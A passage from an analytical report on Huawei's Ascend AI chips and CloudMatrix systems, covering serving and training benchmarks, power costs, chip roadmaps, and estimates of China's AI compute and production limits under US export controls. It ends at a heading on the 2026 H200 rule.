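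A buyer who can't get efficient chips can compensate by using more electricity. Patel and colleagues argue that this suits China, which lacks advanced silicon but has plenty of power. They say China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the United States has in total. Ample power also lets Huawei choose designs that use more electricity, with optical links and hundreds of extra switch chips.

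One CloudMatrix running at full power for a year uses about 4,900 megawatt-hours. Tom's Hardware cites a 2025 price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some parts of China, which would make the annual electricity bill about $274,000. At that price, electricity for Nvidia systems with the same total speed would cost $118,000. The $156,000 difference is small compared with the CloudMatrix's reported price of around $8 million.

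Chinese electricity prices may have fallen less than reports suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* says that they fell by nearly 40% in three years, but that figure seems to come from comparing the 2022 average for mainland China, $90.70, with the $56 that only some regions paid in 2025. Even at $90.70, the extra electricity for one CloudMatrix would cost only about $250,000 a year.

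The comparison is similar for a very large buyer. Matching the 16-bit performance of 100,000 B200s takes about 320,000 910Cs, or 835 CloudMatrix systems. These would draw 467 megawatts, compared with 201 for the B200s. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost around $130 million a year, while either set of chips would cost billions.

The supply of electricity is a bigger concern than its price. A site with a fixed 100-megawatt connection could run 179 CloudMatrix systems, totalling 54 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), or 690 NVL72s, totalling 124 exaflops. An American company that has to wait years for a grid connection would lose more than half of its potential computing power by choosing the weaker chips. A Chinese company that can get power more easily than chips would lose much less. Energy efficiency therefore limits the use of many weaker chips less in China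 than in the West, where it largely determines what a data centre can do.

Electricity can only replace efficiency, though. It doesn't produce more chips, and Huawei depended on foreign factories for most of the 910C's dies.

### Huawei's test with DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues tested how well the CloudMatrix serves DeepSeek-R1. They work for Huawei, which built the system, and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that helped develop the serving software. A Huawei scientist said the paper was meant "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem", according to Tom's Hardware.

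The team used 256 of the 384 chips: 96 to read prompts, in six groups of 16, and 160 to write answers. Those 160 chips have 320 dies, and each die held one expert from every expert layer. Of these dies, 256 held the model's ordinary experts, 32 held extra copies of busy ones, and 32 held copies of an expert that every token uses. The team converted the model to 8-bit whole numbers for the test. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model scored about as well as the version DeepSeek offers online, so the conversion seems to have done little harm.

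The number of tokens each chip can generate per second depends on how long users are willing to wait for each token. The table shows results for prompts of 4,096 tokens.

| Limit per token | Users per chip | Measured time per token | Tokens per second, per chip | Tokens per second, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 | 20 |
| 30 ms | 24 | 24.6 ms | 974 | 41 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 14.9 ms | 538 | 67 |

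Reducing the limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds serves each user more than three times as fast, but the chips produce 72% fewer tokens in total because each fetch of the parameters serves fewer users. Shorter texts raise the total. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, a chip had room for 128 users and produced 2,733 tokens per second.

For Nvidia chips, the team used published results instead of running its own tests. The H800 results came from DeepSeek, and the H100 results came from the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The table's last column shows the writing speed divided by each chip's memory bandwidth, a comparison that isn't in the paper.

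| System | Reading, tokens per second per chip | Writing, tokens per second per chip | Writing, per trillion operations of peak speed | Writing, per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 | 1.29 | 607 |
| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 1.10 | 648 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test | 7,839 | 2,325 | 1.17 | 694 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 | 0.93 | 552 |

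Huawei's claim to beat Nvidia relies on the fourth column. Its 910C chip produces more tokens per unit of peak computing speed, but its peak is lower than the H100's, and it produced about 10% fewer tokens per chip in both reading and writing. Peak speed is also a questionable basis for comparing writing, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Per unit of bandwidth, the 910C is behind both test results and ahead of only the live service, whose average includes real customers' texts of varying lengths.

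Some of the numbers are also partly hypothetical. The reading speed of 6,688 tokens per second in the paper's abstract is a projection that assumes a perfectly even split of work among the experts. The measured speed was 5,655. For writing, the model predicts one token ahead, and the result depends on an assumption that 70% of these predictions are right. The SGLang result uses the same assumption, so it doesn't obviously favour either side, but real services may be slower. The Nvidia tests also served 128 users per chip rather than 96, which tends to raise the total speed.

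The result is still impressive for Huawei, because one 910C did roughly nine-tenths of the work of an H100 on a large, widely used model. A buyer would need only about 11% more chips to match the H100. Earlier reports that put the 910C at 60% of the H100's inference performance may have used less suitable software or smaller systems. The energy difference is also moderate. SemiAnalysis's figures imply 1.46 kW per 910C, including the network, while an H100 in an eight-chip server uses about 1.28 kW without it. Each token would then take about 28% more energy on the CloudMatrix, and the difference would be smaller if the H100's figure included its network.

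There is no reason to expect the same result against Blackwell. The paper includes no Blackwell system, and the NVL72 has the same kind of fast links, with chips that have 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of Huawei's.

Huawei's later paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, reports a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 milliseconds per token, 24% more than in the earlier test. One version uses all 768 dies, with 288 for the experts and 480 for the parts of the model that keep track of each conversation. The cloud service runs models from several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and usually aims for 35 milliseconds per token. It processes prompts on both 910Cs and older 910B chips, but generates all responses on 910Cs to take advantage of the fast network. Commercial use suggests that the system works outside a demonstration,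 though it doesn't verify the exact speeds.

### Training on Ascend chips

Training is a harder test than serving, because one job has to run across thousands of chips for weeks. The best-documented examples are Huawei's Pangu models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes training a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips, and reports utilisation of over 50%. The training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3, because Pangu Ultra uses all its parameters for every token.

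A second model, Pangu Ultra MoE, is closer to DeepSeek's design. It has 718 billion parameters, divides most of them among 256 experts per layer and uses 39 billion for each token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reported a utilisation of 30%. The drop from over 50% is expected when experts on different chips must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek-V3's training on H800s reached about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak by the rough calculation made earlier, so Huawei's result isn't far below it.

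These figures come from the chip's manufacturer, and no outside group appears to have repeated the runs. They also provide little information about the CloudMatrix's network, because Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on ordinary eight-chip servers with links of 200 gigabits per second between them. Huawei could therefore train a large model on weak chips even without the optical system.

If a CloudMatrix achieved the same 30% utilisation, eight of them could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training in about 53 days:

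3.3 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ (8 × 300 petaflops × 0.30) ≈ 4.6 million seconds

DeepSeek trained for about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, while eight CloudMatrix systems have 3,072 chips. On this estimate, a developer needs about 1.5 of Huawei's chips for each H800. The H800's slower 8-bit training would make little difference to this ratio, which is based on the time DeepSeek actually took.

Other Chinese developers say they have trained models on Ascend chips. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, reported training its TeleChat3 models on them, including one with over a trillion parameters. In January 2026 the AI company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. GLM-Image is much smaller than a leading language model. A developer's claim about which chips it used is also hard to check from the finished model, as the dispute over Hunyuan-Large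 showed.

DeepSeek had a worse experience. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Ascend chips for the successor to R1, but that it couldn't complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its offices to help. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable hardware, slower links between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and continued working with Huawei on inference. The failure reportedly delayed the model's release, which had been planned for May.

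The report relied on unnamed sources and didn't give the size of the failed run, but it fits the other evidence. Huawei trains its own models with help from the people who design the chips and write their software. DeepSeek has some of the most skilled engineers in China and had already worked around the H800's slow links, so its difficulties suggest that other customers would struggle too. A problem that a serving system could handle by restarting one server can also make an entire training run fail.

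### How much of the problem is software

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the software most Nvidia users rely on. It translates programs written in PyTorch and other common tools into instructions for Ascend chips. Zuo and colleagues claim that developers can move their programs to CANN with minimal changes and get close to the chips' peak performance. But their own best results required much more work, including new routines for the model's main calculations, a schedule that overlaps the work for two groups of users, and a method for converting the model to 8-bit numbers.

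*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* describes another example. PyTorch normally sends an AI chip one operation at a time, so the chip can sit idle after a short operation while it waits for the next one. When the model generates text, Huawei's engineers avoid this by preparing the whole sequence of operations in advance and sending it to the chip at once. They still send operations one by one when the model processes prompts, because prompts vary in length and each operation is long enough to keep the chip busy. Customers who moved an existing program to Ascend without changing it would have to find and fix such problems themselves.

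The 910C also lacks support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values and which DeepSeek-V3's training partly relied on. The chip's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers. That works well for serving a finished model, but values vary much more widely during training, so a developer would probably train in 16 bits and give up the speed advantage of 8-bit arithmetic.

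Huawei has released CANN as open source to get more developers to improve the software. Huawei (2026) says CANN works with PyTorch, the serving program vLLM and the reinforcement learning tool verl. Better software can raise the useful performance of chips that customers already own, so the disadvantage should shrink over time. But Huawei's next generation of chips has a different internal architecture, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* suggests that developers may have to redesign much of their software for it.

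### Huawei's next chips

Huawei's successors to the 910C come in two types. Chips with names ending in PR are mainly for processing prompts, and those ending in DT are for training and generating answers. The figures below are from Huawei's plans as Tom's Hardware reported them in September 2026, except the 910C's speed, which is from Huawei's serving test.

| Chip | Planned date | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links, both ways |
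|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | 1.5 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | mid-2027 | 2 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4.4 TB/s |
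| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

The Ascend 950s calculate more slowly than the 910C, with a TPP of about 8,000 compared with 12,000, although they can use 8-bit floating-point and 4-bit numbers. Huawei has more than doubled the speed of the links between chips, and the 950DT also has faster memory. Because each chip is slower, a customer who needs raw computing speed will have to buy more of them than before, and Huawei's strategy depends even more on connecting them well.

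Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. Nvidia's VR200, due in late 2026, can train at 35 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, while Huawei's 950DT can train at 2. Replacing one VR200 for this work would take 17 or 18 950DTs. The Ascend 970 would reduce that number to 2.5, but Huawei doesn't plan to release it until 2028, when Nvidia will probably have something better.

### Larger systems, announced and delivered

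Huawei (2025) announced two systems far larger than the CloudMatrix, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips and the Atlas 960 with 15,488. It said it would meet China's demand for computing by combining chips that mainland factories could make. Several SuperPoDs would form a "SuperCluster" of more than 500,000 Ascend 950s or over a million Ascend 960s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* describes this as a way to compete with Nvidia's next generation by using more chips, since Huawei admits that it can't match Nvidia's individual chips.

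The system Huawei has put on sale is smaller than the one it announced. In July 2026 it exhibited an Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, which its product page lists as the maximum. The chips listed there also fall short of the announced specifications.

| Atlas 950 | Announced | Product page |
|---|---|---|
| Largest system | 8,192 chips | 1,024 chips |
| Total 8-bit speed | 8 exaflops | 0.9 exaflops |
| 8-bit speed per chip | 1 petaflop | 0.92 petaflops |
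| Memory per chip | 144 GB | 96 GB |
| Links per chip, both ways | 2.0 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s |

Huawei still says the design can grow to 8,192 chips. It may be waiting for customers who need a system that large, or for enough chips to build one. The company acknowledged in September 2026 that it couldn't make enough chips to meet domestic demand.

The new system doesn't seem to be more energy-efficient than the old one for ordinary calculation. Each cabinet of 64 chips uses about 100 kW and provides 31.1 petaflops at 16 bits, which is 3.2 kW per petaflop, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.87 kW for the CloudMatrix. Huawei's power figure may be closer to a maximum than to normal use, so the true gap could be smaller. The new system provides slightly more memory bandwidth per kilowatt. At 100 kW per cabinet, a SuperCluster of 524,288 chips would need over 800 megawatts for the computing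 cabinets alone.

The Atlas 960 may also turn out smaller than first planned. Huawei unveiled it in September 2026 with a new type of optical link that sits closer to the chip and uses less energy. According to NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026), the technology would let one SuperPoD connect up to 4,000 processors, about a quarter of the 15,488 in the earlier announcement. Huawei says the system will train models with 10 trillion parameters 2.3 times as fast as the Atlas 950. Nobody outside the company can test this speed claim yet, because the first Ascend 960 chips are due in early 2027.

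The deployment figures also come from Huawei, but they describe finished machines. In September 2025 the company said it had installed more than 300 Atlas 900 systems for over 20 customers, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). A year later the number had passed 1,000. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says these were 910C systems, while NDTV Profit says they were the newer Atlas 950. TechNode's version is much more plausible, because it continues the earlier count and Huawei had scheduled the Atlas 950 for the end of 2026.

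How widely the Ascend 950 has been deployed is less clear. Huawei said in September 2026 that its SuperPoD had entered large-scale commercial use, but it didn't name customers or give numbers, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). Its cloud division planned to offer Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first cluster built with the 950DT didn't start operating until mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million, and serves customers outside China. The September claim may have referred mostly to the 950PR. Training needs the 950DT, and Huawei expected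 Chinese developers to begin using the new systems for it in 2027.

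## How much compute China's weaker chips add up to

Huawei says it has installed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix 384 systems. Together, they would contain at least 384,000 Ascend 910C chips and have the peak speed of about 290,000 H100s. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. At that rate, Nvidia would ship as much computing power as Huawei's 1,000 systems in about five days.

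Researchers usually express national totals in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. If the chip doesn't support 8-bit floating-point numbers, Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead. A 910C counts as about three-quarters of an H100 and an Ascend 950 as half.

### Processor dies

Each 910C or Ascend 950 needs two working processor dies. Export controls prevent Huawei from ordering them from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, so it relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. SMIC therefore has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and riskier. SMIC's best mass-production process, from the 7-nanometre generation of chip manufacturing, fits 113 million transistors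 into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Many of SMIC's dies don't work. IFP cites reports that between 5% and 20% of China's Ascend dies were usable in 2025, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. Large dies suffer most, because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the usable share, or yield, is:

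yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect rate, 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The table applies that defect rate to Huawei's AI chips and leaves out losses in packaging.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
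| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 5 | 13 |

Using smaller dies makes each chip slower but gets more than twice as much compute from each wafer. That gain probably explains why Huawei made the 950 slower than the 910C.

SMIC seems to have enough wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, Ascend chips get at most 20,000 wafers a month. At the yields in the table, that would make about 6 million Ascend 950s a year, four times the number of chips of all types that Huawei expected to ship in 2026. But at a 5% yield, the same wafers would make fewer than half a million 910Cs, so processor dies could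 still become the bottleneck if SMIC's yields are as low as the worst reports suggest.

So far, Huawei's large stock of dies from TSMC has made SMIC's yields matter less. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei got around the ban by ordering the wafers through another company, Sophgo, and spent around $500 million on them. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had examined by April 2025 contained TSMC dies.

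That stock was big enough to supply nearly every Ascend chip then in use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 600,000 910Bs, which have one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which have two. Together they contain 1.9 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.4 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. Huawei's past sales are therefore weak evidence of how many AI chips SMIC can make. The Ascend 950 is a better test because Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC for it.

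### Memory

Memory is the tightest limit. Before the US restrictions of December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from Samsung. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them. A 910C uses eight stacks, so after packaging losses Huawei's share would be enough for about a million chips. Huawei had used most of its HBM stockpile by the end of 2025.

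Epoch AI works out Huawei's 2026 production from the memory available for each type of chip. The last two columns use the chips' rated speeds and bandwidths.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents by calculation | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| Ascend 910C | remaining foreign stock | 430,000 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
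| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 1.15 million |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. Half use a cheaper, slower type of memory that China can already make in quantity. That memory is good enough for processing prompts, the 950PR's main use. The smuggling estimate is especially uncertain because Epoch AI based it on unusual revenue increases at two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

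Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. It assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and its smaller rival XMC produced enough HBM for 240,000 chips in 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei hadn't named the source of its HBM. Both can be true only if "volume" means considerably more than the million or so stacks those chips would need.

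Unlike per-chip export limits, limits on chipmaking equipment and HBM cap China's total compute. Huawei can pay smugglers, use slower memory or wait for CXMT to expand, but it can't just order more HBM, as Chinese companies could with H20s. Even so, Sophgo's orders and the HBM stock gave Huawei about two years of production that the controls were meant to prevent.

### The Council on Foreign Relations estimate

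McGuire published his estimate in December 2025, shortly after President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Some officials had defended the decision by arguing that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire tested that claim by multiplying the number of chips each company was likely to make by the chips' TPP in its published plans.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
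|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

He assumes that Huawei makes only 910Cs in 2025, that 910Cs are half of its chips in 2026, and that it makes only Ascend 950s in 2027. For Nvidia, he assumes that each new generation makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. Huawei's share falls even though it makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, because its chips get slower while Nvidia's get much faster. On these figures, Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia.

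Under the same assumptions, Huawei would have enough 910Cs by the end of 2027 for fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems, and enough 950s for about 600 of the 8,192-chip SuperPoDs. Nvidia could build almost 300,000 racks of 72 chips over the same period.

McGuire's Nvidia figures are somewhat high. The 4% share for 2026 implies an average TPP of about 74,000 per Nvidia chip, while Epoch AI's estimate implies about 62,000. McGuire seems to use the chips' 4-bit speeds, and Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds. With Epoch AI's average, Huawei's share in the aggressive case would be about 5%.

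### Shipments in 2026

Shipment data from IDC, a market research firm, allow a partial check of these forecasts. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. To reach McGuire's aggressive figure for 2026, Huawei would have to ship 1.43 million in the second half, two and a half times as many as in the first. Reaching Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million would take 928,000, or 62% more than in the first half. That is possible, since Huawei had planned to introduce the 950DT late in the year.

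McGuire's median case looks too low. Huawei would pass a million chips in 2026 even if its sales grew only slowly after June. His aggressive figure for 2025 was 800,000, which he described as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI's later central estimate is also 800,000.

Huawei's revenue forecast suggests a lower total. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a 2026 forecast of $12 billion, or $8,000 per chip if Huawei ships 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. The 950PR is probably much cheaper, but the forecast gives no reason to expect more than 1.5 million chips.

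Chinese companies other than Huawei add many chips but much less compute. In IDC's data, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 19% of the Chinese market, compared with Huawei's 28%. In ChinaTalk's figures, T-Head's chips average only 0.15 of an H100 each, which helps explain why all the designers other than Huawei account for about 23% of the compute in Chinese-made chips.

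### Estimates in a common unit

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a lower forecast for the whole of China. It averages two estimates of Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis estimated 300,000 910Cs, based on the HBM available, and Bloomberg estimated 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a planned successor, the 910D. The average is equivalent to 390,000 H200s or 390,000 H100s, since the two chips have the same TPP. This was less than half the number of H200s that a new US rule would have allowed China to buy.

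IFP's estimate is part of a set of scenarios for US chip sales to China in 2026. It expects China to make the equivalent of 167,000 B300s and American companies 6.89 million. It also assumes that US buyers get 75% of the American chips that don't go to China, and buyers in allied countries the rest. If China gets none, the US advantage in new compute is:

0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000 = 31

If smugglers take 4% of American production, China gets another 276,000 B300-equivalents and the US advantage in new compute drops to a factor of between 11 and 12. If the US government allows sales of the B30A and China buys 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, the United States gets 4 times as much new compute as China. In IFP's most extreme scenario, where every US chip company makes similar sales, China gets 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

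The table converts IFP's figures at 3.8 H100s per B300, the ratio of the TPPs it uses.

| Estimate for 2026 | What it covers | H100-equivalents for China | US compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Huawei's production | 120,000 | Nvidia's output: nearly 200 |
| CNAS | China's production | 390,000 | not given |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei's production | 630,000 | Nvidia's output: about 50 |
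| IFP, no exports or smuggling | China's production | 630,000 | US buyers: 31 |
| Epoch AI, all types of memory | Huawei's production | 880,000 | Nvidia's output: 26 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | Huawei's production | 1.3 million | Nvidia's output: about 25 |
| IFP, 4% smuggled | production and smuggled chips | 1.7 million | US buyers: 11 to 12 |
| IFP, B30A sales | production and legal imports | 4.9 million | US buyers: 4 |

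The production estimates differ mainly because of memory. SemiAnalysis expected the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei to a few hundred thousand chips, and CNAS used its estimate. Epoch AI's later estimate includes 750,000 chips that don't use HBM. If the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 were as fast as Epoch AI's average for the year, they provided about 336,000 H100-equivalents. The four other large Chinese suppliers probably added around 65,000. On that basis, China matched CNAS's forecast for the full year by the end of June.

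The multiples also measure different things. McGuire and Epoch AI compare Huawei with everything Nvidia makes for customers worldwide. IFP compares Chinese buyers with US buyers only, but includes chips from other American companies such as Google and Amazon. IFP also rates the B300 at its 4-bit speed. If all the American chips were B300s and developers used 8-bit numbers, the 31-fold advantage would fall to about 19-fold.

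Despite these differences, every estimate of Huawei's or China's own production is less than 6% of Epoch AI's figure of 23 million for Nvidia. China's total compute depends much more on how many foreign chips it can get than on its own production. In IFP's scenario, B30A sales would have provided more than six times as much compute as IFP expected China to produce.

IFP's ban scenarios don't exactly match 2026 either. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of the year, but didn't say which models or whether the figure included smuggled chips. If they were all as weak as the H20, they would add only about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The same number of H200s would add 678,000, twice what Huawei shipped.

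### What China already has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies can use a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Annual production is only part of that total.

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |

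Chinese-made chips are about a third of this total. Rented chips are the largest category, and their figure is the least certain. Export limits on individual chips don't cover rented chips that stay outside China.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, estimates the total from the work the chips do. Corvino calculates that training and running China's models takes at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use at any time, which gives a total of 2.8 million, the same as the other method. That agreement depends on the 20% assumption, since 30% would have given 1.9 million.

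### How much one training run can use

A developer can't use a whole country's chips on one model, because companies buy them separately, install them in different places and use most of them to serve customers. Corvino's total includes only about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training and research. He derives that figure from the amount of training Chinese developers do in a year, assuming the chips are busy 80% of the time, so it doesn't represent a single cluster.

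If one developer had all 128,000 H200-equivalents and achieved 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 230 days. At the 30% utilisation that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, it would take around 300 days. For comparison, McGuire estimates that xAI's Colossus, the largest data centre of late 2025, had about 275,000 H200-equivalents.

A government determined to train one very large model could gather more chips. Huawei's 910Cs and 950DTs from 2026 add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's figures. At 30% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in 78 days. But the cluster would need 750,000 chips and more than a gigawatt of electricity. Meta's test with 98,000 chips suggested that failures alone would waste a fifth of the time, and this cluster would be nearly eight times as large. Using them all for one model would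 also leave other Chinese developers with few new chips for training.

A low national total of compute doesn't rule out China training one leading model. It has more effect on how many such models China can train at once, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many people can use the models.

Rented chips can help with training if a single foreign data centre has enough of them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would be a serious problem for a job split between, say, China and Malaysia, but much less of one for a job that runs entirely in Malaysia.

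### Calculation and memory bandwidth

H100-equivalents also understate how well China can run trained models. The roughly 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's count make up only 8% of China's total in H100-equivalents, but they have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s.

Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on bandwidth than on calculating speed. Its 2026 chips provide about 5% to 6% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's chips that year, but less than 4% of their calculating speed. If only chips with Chinese HBM are counted, Epoch AI expects the share of Nvidia's bandwidth to rise from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, and the share of its calculating speed to reach only about 1%.

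By 2028 memory may no longer be Huawei's main disadvantage. Epoch AI divides the gap in compute from chips with Chinese HBM into two parts:

2026: 73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times as much usable HBM × 9 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's chips do more calculation per gigabyte of memory. Huawei could respond by putting more processor dies beside each stack of memory, though it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

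### The case for faster growth

Some estimates of China's chip production are far higher than these. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reports that, before the United States approved H200 sales, its officials concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The figure comes from an insider's account, and the article doesn't include the calculation behind it. Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 make the claim look wrong for that year.

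The record of past forecasts is better evidence for this view. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei alone shipped more than that in the first six months, according to IDC. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says Huawei made about 200,000 910Bs in 2024, equivalent to roughly 67,000 H100s. The 880,000 H100 equivalents expected for 2026 would be a 13-fold increase in two years.

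Much of that growth came from TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory, which Huawei can't easily replace. But the supply of Chinese parts is growing too. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a future in which chipmakers such as SMIC double their wafer output and Huawei uses advanced packaging to make up for weaker manufacturing. SemiAnalysis says Huawei is also building its own factories, and that export controls don't cover all of them. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

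Epoch AI's forecast already includes this expansion of HBM. Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, to around a million H100-equivalents a year, while Nvidia's would grow fourfold, to nearly 100 million. Even if Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

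In its most optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is more than half of what Nvidia was expected to ship in 2026 but only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. The equipment and memory controls would have kept Huawei more than four years behind Nvidia in annual output, but the limit they place on China's compute would be many times higher than in 2026.

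## The 2026 H200 rule and its cap on shipments to China

In January 2026 the United States added a limit on quantity to its limits on individual chips. President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It made export licences easier to obtain, provided China gets no more than half as many H200s as American customers have received.

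### What an exporter has to certify

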